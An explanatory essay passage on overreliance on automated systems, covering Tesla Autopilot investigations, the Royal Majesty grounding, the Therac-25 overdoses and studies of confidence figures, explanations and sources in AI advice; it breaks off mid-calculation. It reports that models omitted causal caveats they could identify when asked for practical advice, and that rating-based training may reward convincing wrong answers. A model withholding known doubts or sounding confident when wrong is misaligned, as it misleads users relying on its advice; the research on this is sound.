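The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot happened in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla Model S drove under a truck crossing the road. NHTSA closed its first investigation without seeking a recall, but criticised how Tesla marketed the system, according to AgriNews (2023). It opened another in 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked on highways.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed that investigation, covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

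| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road where grip was low, such as on wet surfaces | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 111 |

The frontal collisions are the clearest evidence of inattention. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA examined the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had still passed Tesla's checks for attention, which relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel. AgriNews reports that some drivers found the checks easy to fool.

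Low-grip roads were outside Tesla's recommendations for using Autopilot, so those 145 crashes involve a limit that Tesla had communicated in some form. NHTSA worked mainly from videos, vehicle data and Tesla's accounts of the crashes, which cannot establish whether the drivers knew about that limit. In the 111 unintentional switch-offs, cruise control stayed on after Autosteer stopped, so the car kept its speed but no longer held its lane. A driver who knew every limit in the manual could still miss that change, so unclear displays are part of the problem.

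NHTSA concluded that weak checks on drivers, combined with a permissive system, had left a "critical safety gap" between drivers' expectations and the system's abilities. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. The agency did not blame the manual's wording, so the case provides little evidence about whether better-written instructions would have helped. It provides more evidence that written limits can do little to counter the influence of a product's name, its advertising and the experience of driving it.

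### The recall and the inquiry into it

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. It acknowledged that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when a driver switched it on. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to the feature.

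The recall was meant to correct misuse, but it left another of the gaps described above because the update came without training. Drivers could read a text summary or skip it, and CSET notes that videos posted by users suggest the instructions were easy to ignore.

In April 2024, on the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons for the inquiry, including crashes in updated cars and a remedy that was partly optional and easy to reverse in that part. Tesla had also made later changes that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include them. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) counts at least 20 crashes after the update. It also reports that when NHTSA tested the system with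 the camera obscured, the agency could find no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update. The crash count shows that the update did not end the problem, but without the distance driven, it does not show whether crashes became less common.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion as of December 2026. Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It remains unknown how much the update changed drivers' behaviour.

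Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a standalone product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), which adds that this also steered owners towards a paid subscription to Full Self-Driving. In February, the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Its advanced package is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which at least includes the main limit in the name. NHTSA is separately investigating how well that package performs in poor visibility.

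### Are drivers responsible if they ignore clear instructions?

Tesla's lawyers argued in California that its statements were not misleading because it had repeatedly told drivers that they must actively supervise the features, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). A broader argument is that an adult who ignores a clear instruction is responsible for what follows. NHTSA's figures partly support this view, since many of the drivers had five seconds or more to look up and brake.

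Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Full Self-Driving for years before he crashed in 2026. He wrongly assumed that the system was on, bent down to pick up a phone, and veered into oncoming traffic. Carscoops reports that he took full responsibility. But his mistake about whether the system was on resembles the confusion that NHTSA had identified in Autopilot two years earlier, so a maker could have expected drivers to make it.

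Misuse is foreseeable when the maker can predict it, even without intending it. NHTSA saw the same pattern of misuse across all Tesla's models and hardware versions, which is hard to explain by a few reckless individuals. Tesla also had an early sign weeks before the 2016 crash, when its president, Jon McNeill, wrote in an email about missing exits while absorbed in calls and messages with Autopilot on, adding "I know, I know, not a recommended use". McNeill broke an instruction he already knew, so clearer wording would not have helped.

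NHTSA's crash counts do not show how common misuse is, and gaps in Tesla's data leave the crash rate uncertain. But even uncommon misuse can be foreseeable. If only 1% of the recalled cars had drivers who stopped watching the road, that would be about 20,000 cars.

Even when a driver is at fault for looking away, the maker can also be at fault for a system that lets drivers do so for long periods. Inattentive drivers also put other people at risk. In March 2023 a Model Y in North Carolina hit a child getting off a school bus, and NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Blaming the driver may be fair, but it protects other people only if it changes how drivers behave.

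## How do opaque outputs lead operators to overtrust a system?

Even an operator who remembers the whole manual has to judge each recommendation from what is on the screen. An output is opaque if it does not show how the system reached its answer, how uncertain that answer is, or whether the system is working normally. A dosing program that displays only "40 mg" is opaque in all three ways. The pharmacist cannot see which weight or kidney test the program used, whether the case was borderline, or whether the link to the laboratory failed that morning and left the program using last month's results.

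Opaque outputs do harm mainly because operators don't check everything. Checking takes time, and the system would be useless to an operator who redid all of its work.

### The cost of checking

A simple model treats the decision to check as a comparison of costs. It is worth checking a piece of advice when

*p* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *H* is the harm if nobody notices, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the expected loss from an unnoticed error. (This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, the left side halves.)

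Suppose the dosing program is wrong once in 100 doses, a wrong dose costs the hospital an average of £2,000 in extra treatment, and the pharmacist's time costs £1 a minute. If the screen shows the patient's data and the rule the program applied, a check takes five minutes. If it shows only the dose, the pharmacist has to find the records and redo the calculation, which takes half an hour.

| What the screen shows | Chance of error, as the pharmacist sees it | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Worth checking? |
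|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, data and rule | 1% | £20 | £5 | Yes |
| Dose only | 1% | £20 | £30 | No |
| Dose, data and rule | 0.1% | £2 | £5 | Apparently not |

A pharmacist who skips the check with the opaque, dose-only screen has judged the odds correctly and is not biased, because checking 100 doses would cost £3,000 and prevent one £2,000 error. With the fuller screen, the same checks would cost £500. The dose-only screen therefore leaves the hospital £1,500 worse off per 100 doses, since it bears the £2,000 error instead of paying £500 to prevent it.

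In the last row, the pharmacist has misjudged them and skips a check that would have been worthwhile. Opacity encourages this mistake too, because operators can't count errors they don't notice against the program. After a year of such errors, the program may seem ten times safer than it is.

Showing how likely each dose is to be correct could help even if checking stayed expensive. Suppose 10 of the 100 doses are doubtful, and the one error is among them. Each of the ten then has a 10% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of £200, so even a half-hour check is worthwhile. Checking only those ten would cost £300. If the program presents all 100 doses the same way, the pharmacist cannot tell which ten to check. The display helps only if the confidence it shows is accurate and people act on it.

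### Does extra effort make people accept more errors?

People rarely do such calculations, but some experiments suggest that they respond to the same quantities. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied the effort of correcting a machine among 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The figures were presented as extracted by an AI, but the researchers had chosen them to control the errors. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and some also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect.

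People who had to type the value rejected fewer figures overall and accepted more of the wrong ones. The researchers describe this as a "weak tendency" to avoid work. Accuracy did not suffer, because the extra step also discouraged people from rejecting correct figures. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and a regression that controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other factors found no difference.

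Participants could look at the table and form a view before deciding whether to type, so the typing added effort only to disagreeing with the machine. Workplaces also make disagreeing harder. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who doubted a sepsis alert, needed a physician's approval to override it.

The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors where the figure had a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen. Applying a definition takes more thought than glancing at the table to spot a wrong digit. This fits the cost-of-checking model, but participants may also have tried to apply the definitions and failed.

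Evidence on the harm side of the inequality is harder to interpret. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a 75p bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, and this had no consistent effect. It was a weak test, because the bonus was worth an average of 7.5p per person, or less than a penny a table. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while all four that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check properly. However, experts can also check more easily, so the comparison does not separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of easier checking.

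People also seem to check less when they expect fewer errors. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) describes a labelling experiment with 54 participants. Those helped by a weak AI opened a fuller view of the material in 29% of tasks, compared with 17% for those helped by a stronger AI. Checking less may be a sensible way to save effort, but it becomes dangerous when a system fails and its output looks the same as before.

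### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the satellite navigation antenna came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known point, speed and heading. This method does not correct for wind or current, which pushed the ship sideways at about half a knot. The next night, about 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

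The receiver did indicate the change. It chirped for one second and then displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite position. The letters were very small, and the screen was in the chart room behind the main console. The receiver also had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not used it. The map on the main console continued to show the ship on its planned route.

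The console did not change because the manufacturers of the receiver and the autopilot had made different assumptions. Raytheon's receiver marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read that marker, because its designers expected a receiver without satellite data to send blanks or a position that stopped changing.

The autopilot had its own loud alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading data, the two positions were almost identical, so the alarm could not detect the failure.

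The officers could easily have checked the satellite receiver against Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on board that showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. They already plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the satellite receiver, so the plots could not reveal its error. Two of them testified that they had compared the two systems at times during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The officers also read the coordinates from the same screen that displayed "DR" and "SOL". They knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

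The officers underestimated the chance of error. The navigation system had been reliable for three and a half years. When the satellite signal had failed before, the loud alarm had usually sounded and the map had jumped about. This time the alarm did not sound, and the officers had come to rely on it instead of looking at the receiver.

Opacity explains less of what happened in the final hours. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar and assumed, without confirming it by eye, that it marked the entrance to the shipping lanes. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He took no action when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting, it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

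The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on automation, inadequate training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It also found that a continuous alarm would have alerted the crew soon after they left Bermuda. They would then have had more than a day to correct the course.

### The Therac-25

The officers of the Royal Majesty received one brief signal that something was wrong, whereas operators of the Therac-25 received such signals all the time but could not tell what they meant. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or electron beams. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. AECL had installed only eleven of the machines.

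When the machine stopped itself, the screen might show only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, quotes a memorandum in which the US Food and Drug Administration found that the operator's manual did not mention these codes. The maintenance manual listed the numbers without explaining them. If the machine classed the fault as minor, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times before the machine required a full reset.

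At one clinic, the machine reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Investigating each one for ten minutes would have taken more than six and a half hours of treatment time, whereas pressing "P" took a moment. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She had understood from her training that the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. In the terms of the inequality, investigating took a lot of time and the chance of harm seemed close to zero.

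In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Leveson and Turner report that the centre's only explanation of this message was a sheet attached to the machine, which described it as a "dose input 2" error. The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose was either too high or too low.

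The patient had already received a massive overdose when the treatment resumed, and he felt another shock. His prescription was for 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested he may have received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, concentrated in a small area. He died five months later.

Operators elsewhere had reacted in the same way. *Accident Accounts*, from the Computing Cases website, describes an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The screen indicated that the patient had received no dose, and the operator pressed "P" four more times after the first attempt.

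These displays were wrong as well as unclear, so an operator who believed them had good reason to continue. A plain message that the dose might be too high might have stopped the operator in Tyler from resuming the treatment and might have protected the next patient, though it would have come too late to prevent the first overdose, which took less than a second. After the accident, an AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose anyone, and neither AECL's tests nor the hospital's checks found a fault. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw "Malfunction 54" again while treating another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator worked out only after this second accident that correcting the prescription quickly triggered the fault.

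A better display would not have removed the underlying danger. The earlier Therac-20 had the same software error, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error only blew fuses.

### What is different about language models?

The designers of the Royal Majesty's and Therac-25's systems could have displayed a specific fact, such as the loss of the satellite signal or the possibility of an excessive dose. But a language model may give a wrong answer even when every part of the system is working as designed, so there may be no fault to report.

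A system's fluency can also lead operators to overtrust it. People who explain something fluently often know the subject, so listeners reasonably treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. Fluency is a weaker sign in language models, which can write equally fluent and assured text whether the content is right or wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. Models also use the same voice in every field, so people without specialist knowledge have little to help them judge an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an earlier study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

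Language models sometimes express doubt, but how much they express can depend on how the user asks. Okumura gave four models business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models correctly said so in 91.7% to 100% of responses when the question was framed as academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same evidence. After a short request to reconsider the causal relationships, the rate rose again to between 71.4% and 100%.

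The models could therefore identify the problem but usually left it out of the advice. A manager who reads only the advice would have no reason to suspect that a differently worded question would have produced a warning. Okumura did not test how readers responded, so the experiment does not show how many people would have followed the advice.

Yazan and colleagues asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed each person three right and three wrong answers from a chatbot. Participants could look things up online, and the researchers tracked which web pages they visited. Some people always checked the answers and others never did, and their prior trust in chatbots influenced whether they checked more than the properties of the answer did. The cost-of-checking model would predict this if an answer gives little indication of whether it is wrong, because people then have to rely on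 their general opinion of chatbots. Participants were also more likely to agree with wrong answers when the chatbot had a warm conversational style.

Each participant received 10p per question whether or not the answer was right, so a wrong answer had little consequence for them. Looking up one fact also takes less effort than checking a long reply. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained claims worth checking.

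A general-purpose model also has no fixed operating limits to display. Tesla could specify that Autosteer was for controlled-access highways, and a car can in principle detect whether it is on one. Users of a language model may ask about tax, a rash or a bridge design, and its maker cannot test every kind of question in advance. A deployer can restrict the model to a narrower task, such as answering questions about one company's products, and test it within those limits.

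Users cannot easily work out a system's limits either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". In February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled with some apparently simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. When a human adviser succeeds at a hard task, that is usually good evidence that they can do an easier one. A person who assumes the same of a language model may stop checking its answers on tasks where it is still unreliable.

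## Do confidence figures, explanations and sources help people reject wrong advice?

Makers often respond to overreliance by having the system show how confident it is, give reasons for its answer, or link to its sources. Each of these could make errors easier to spot, which should reduce overreliance under the cost-of-checking model. But each could also make wrong advice more convincing.

### Confidence figures

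If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be correct. An operator could then take the advice when the confidence figure is higher than their own chance of being right, and otherwise decide for themselves.

That rule can do harm when the figures are wrong. Suppose a system displays 90% confidence but is right in only 70 of every 100 such cases, and an operator working alone would get 80 of them right. The operator sees 90%, sensibly follows the advice, and gets 70 right, ten fewer than without it. If the figure had been accurate, following the advice would have produced ten more correct decisions than working alone.

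A confidence figure can be perfectly calibrated and still not help an operator reject wrong advice. If a system is right 80% of the time and displays 80% for every case, the operator cannot tell which answers to doubt. Another system might accurately display 95% for half of the cases and 65% for the other half. An operator who would be right 80% of the time in either half can follow this system in the first half, decide alone in the second, and get 87.5% right overall. This gain depends on the operator doing better than the system where the system is unsure. Cases that are hard for a machine may be hard for people too, and an operator who would get only 60% of the doubtful cases right should still follow the 65% advice.

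Confidence figures that were accurate in testing may also stop being accurate in use. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an AI system that had performed well on its test set of arm and hand X-rays. On 21 examinations from an Australian hospital, it was right only 12 times. In one examination, it reported 99.3% confidence but missed a pathology. A calibrated system would be wrong about once in 140 answers at that confidence, so a single miss does not prove that the figures were inaccurate. But nine errors in 21 examinations give little reason to trust them.

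Operators also need to know what a confidence figure measures. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked factual claims with help from an AI system. For one claim about windmills, the screen showed that the system judged it false "with 31% certainty". The researchers had calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divided its probability between "true" and "false". If certainty is one minus the entropy in bits, for example, a model that gives "false" a probability of 81.5% has a certainty of 31%. A reader who took 31% as the chance that the verdict was right would distrust it and think "true" more likely, since there were only two possible verdicts.

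People respond to confidence figures. Participants in the fact-checking study used 63% of the verdicts shown with high certainty and 47% of those shown with low certainty. This did not help them, because the researchers had chosen claims for which the high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as the low-certainty ones.

Better-calibrated confidence figures may be more useful. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The AI's raw confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them first. With beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone was right 84% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. However, no group saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so the experiment does not show how much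 of the gain came from the confidence figures.

### Confidence in words

Language models can also express doubt in words. *U-Lens* (2026) suggests that users may find this more intuitive than numbers, because people express doubt to each other the same way. But words are much less precise. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Earlier experiments found that people also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

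A well-calibrated model could still mislead its readers. If it describes a drug interaction as "possible" when its estimated probability is 20%, a pharmacist may take the word to mean 60%.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Two phrases with almost the same meaning, "I'm pretty sure it's" and "I'm fairly sure it's", had rates of 52% and 68%. Chance could explain the gap between these two, because the reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people also relied more on confidently worded answers in other languages.

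In the multilingual study, people read only the beginning of an answer and said whether they would use it or look up the question themselves. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether expressing doubt in words leads to better decisions. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants received answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For some, half of the answers included a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while for others the phrase was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

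| What participants saw | Final answers that matched the AI's | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no expressed doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

Only the first-person phrases made a statistically significant difference. They reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong and said it was unsure, participants in the first-person group were right 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who answered the same questions without the AI.

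The fictional AI expressed doubt at random, about right answers as well as wrong ones. In the first-person group, the phrase raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right. If *p* is the share of AI answers that are right, random doubt helps as long as

8.4 × (1 − *p*) > 3 × *p*,

which is true when *p* is below about 0.74. With the impersonal phrase, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so the threshold falls to about 0.57. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis. They suggest, though, that a model which is usually right would have to express doubt mainly when it is wrong, because doubt scattered over all its answers would make its users less accurate.

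### Explanations

People have hoped that explanations would expose errors, since a wrong answer should often come with a bad reason. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a confidence figure alone, in groups of about 100 people. They used questions from the US law school admission test as well as the reviews, for which the explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

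The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people were 88% accurate with explanations and 89% accurate with confidence figures alone. When the AI was wrong about a beer review or a law school question, people who saw reasons for its answer did worse than those who saw only its confidence. Showing people the best argument for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low made them agree less often with the doubtful recommendations, but it did not make them more accurate overall.

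Sunnie Kim, who led the study of medical questions, later led *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Its 308 participants each received eight difficult factual questions, with one answer to each from a fictional model. Half of the answers were wrong. Depending on the question, the answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

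| What came with the answer | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without sources, an explanation made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, so overreliance increased. But participants' overall accuracy also rose, from 44.5% to 47.7%, because explanations increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. Overreliance and accuracy can change in unexpected combinations, as in the invented example of a warning at the start.

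Participants could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. On average, they rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. The choice of questions may have contributed to this. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered each question correctly, so participants had little knowledge to check an explanation against, and the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Length may also matter, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

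### When explanations help

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. In an earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its total by listing the calories in each ingredient. To check the list, a person would have to estimate every ingredient, which is no easier than estimating the meal.

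The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, those who saw an explanation overrelied less than those who saw only the answer. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further. A larger payment for correct answers also reduced it, which is better evidence that stakes matter than the experiment on company reports, where the bonus was tiny.

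To help people reject wrong advice, an explanation has to make checking the answer easier than working it out alone. A route drawn through a maze does this unusually well, because finding a route can take minutes but tracing one to see whether it hits a wall takes seconds. Step-by-step arithmetic also makes an answer easier to check. A paragraph arguing for a diagnosis usually doesn't, because the reader needs medical knowledge to judge the argument.

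Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an AI system, do not meet the condition well. A radiographer who sees a bright patch over a wrist still has to decide whether the bone is broken. In the X-ray study above, 94 radiographers and students judged the images alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's verdict and confidence figure. On examinations that showed a pathology, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap and rose to 72.4% after the verdict. On examinations that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and to 57.5% after the verdict.

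Some of this may be due to the setting. Many participants used a phone or home computer, and their initial accuracy across all examinations was 52%, barely better than guessing. They also always saw the heatmap before the verdict, so they did not yet know what conclusion it was meant to support.

Jabbour and colleagues, however, found little benefit from heatmaps in a larger randomised experiment published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heatmap and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the nursing experiment described earlier, notes on the relevant data did not protect participants from misleading predictions either.

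An explanation can also be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer, as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. This need not matter to someone who checks the answer itself, such as a calculation, but it does matter to someone who uses the explanation to judge the system, for example to see whether an X-ray model relied on the bone or on a label in the corner of the image. In the interviews that preceded the 308-person experiment, nine of 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers.

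### Sources and contradictions

Sources did better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment. On their own, sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%.

This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants who opened at least one source for a question were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they opened none. These figures probably overstate the benefit of opening a source, since careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly.

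The quality of the links must have helped, because they all led to real, relevant pages that were usually accurate and so could contradict a wrong answer. Language models do not always provide such sources. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible, so unopened links could increase overreliance when they lead to irrelevant or nonexistent pages.

People rejected the most wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation, but this may not be the best choice for a maker. At the rates in the table, with a model that is right 90% of the time, participants would be right in about 74% of cases with both sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would lead to more right answers only if the model was right less than about 57% of the time. These projections assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model, which they may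 not.

Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, other features of those questions might explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would let users make this important check with almost no effort.

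People read sources much more often when they are easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict, behind boxes that participants could open. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to these choices. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty figure. Participants who received a real explanation read less. In those two groups, 55% and 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group without one. Some participants apparently relied on the explanation instead of the evidence.

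The experiment probably encouraged more checking than an ordinary screen would, because participants knew their job was to assess the AI and could choose to "do more research" without having to do it. They used 36% of the incorrect verdicts, but this rate is therefore not comparable with the rate at which people accepted wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study, where participants had to commit to an answer. Every group in the experiment also had access to the documents, so it cannot show how much the documents reduced overreliance.

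The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants in the study looked for other signs of reliability, such as statistics. A document full of numbers could seem trustworthy even though nobody knew where the numbers came from.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Another is human agency, which means the model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

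*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on how OpenAI wants to balance advice against the user's own judgement. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, such as that they might later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude can just write the code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but someone who has asked to improve their own skills needs a different kind of help.

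These documents state what the companies intend, but their models may behave differently. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The experiment on business advice in the previous section measured a similar gap, between the doubts models could identify and those they passed on to the user.

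Users' preferences may make the gap harder to close. In the study of medical questions, people who saw the system express doubt in the first person rated their willingness to use it again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no doubt. Companies often train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Kim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. If people rate explanations of wrong answers as highly as explanations of right ones, this training may reward a model for sounding convincing even when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend that makers evaluate how well explanations help people rely on a system appropriately, as well as how satisfying people find them.

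## Do warnings and disclaimers change what people do?

A warning takes less work to provide than confidence figures or sources, which a system has to produce separately for each answer. The maker can write one sentence, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and show it with every answer. But the warning protects people only if it changes what they do.

### How a warning works

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model of the steps between a warning and a change in behaviour. In simplified form, a reader has to notice the warning, understand it, believe that it applies to them and act on it. A failure at any step makes the warning useless. The officers of the Royal Majesty did not notice the letters "DR" on their receiver. The Therac-25 operator in Texas noticed "Malfunction 54" but had no way to understand it.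 Tesla's president knew that drivers should not get absorbed in calls while using Autopilot, but did so anyway.

Suppose that 60% of readers notice a warning, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it applies to them, and half of those act on it. The share who complete the chain is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168,

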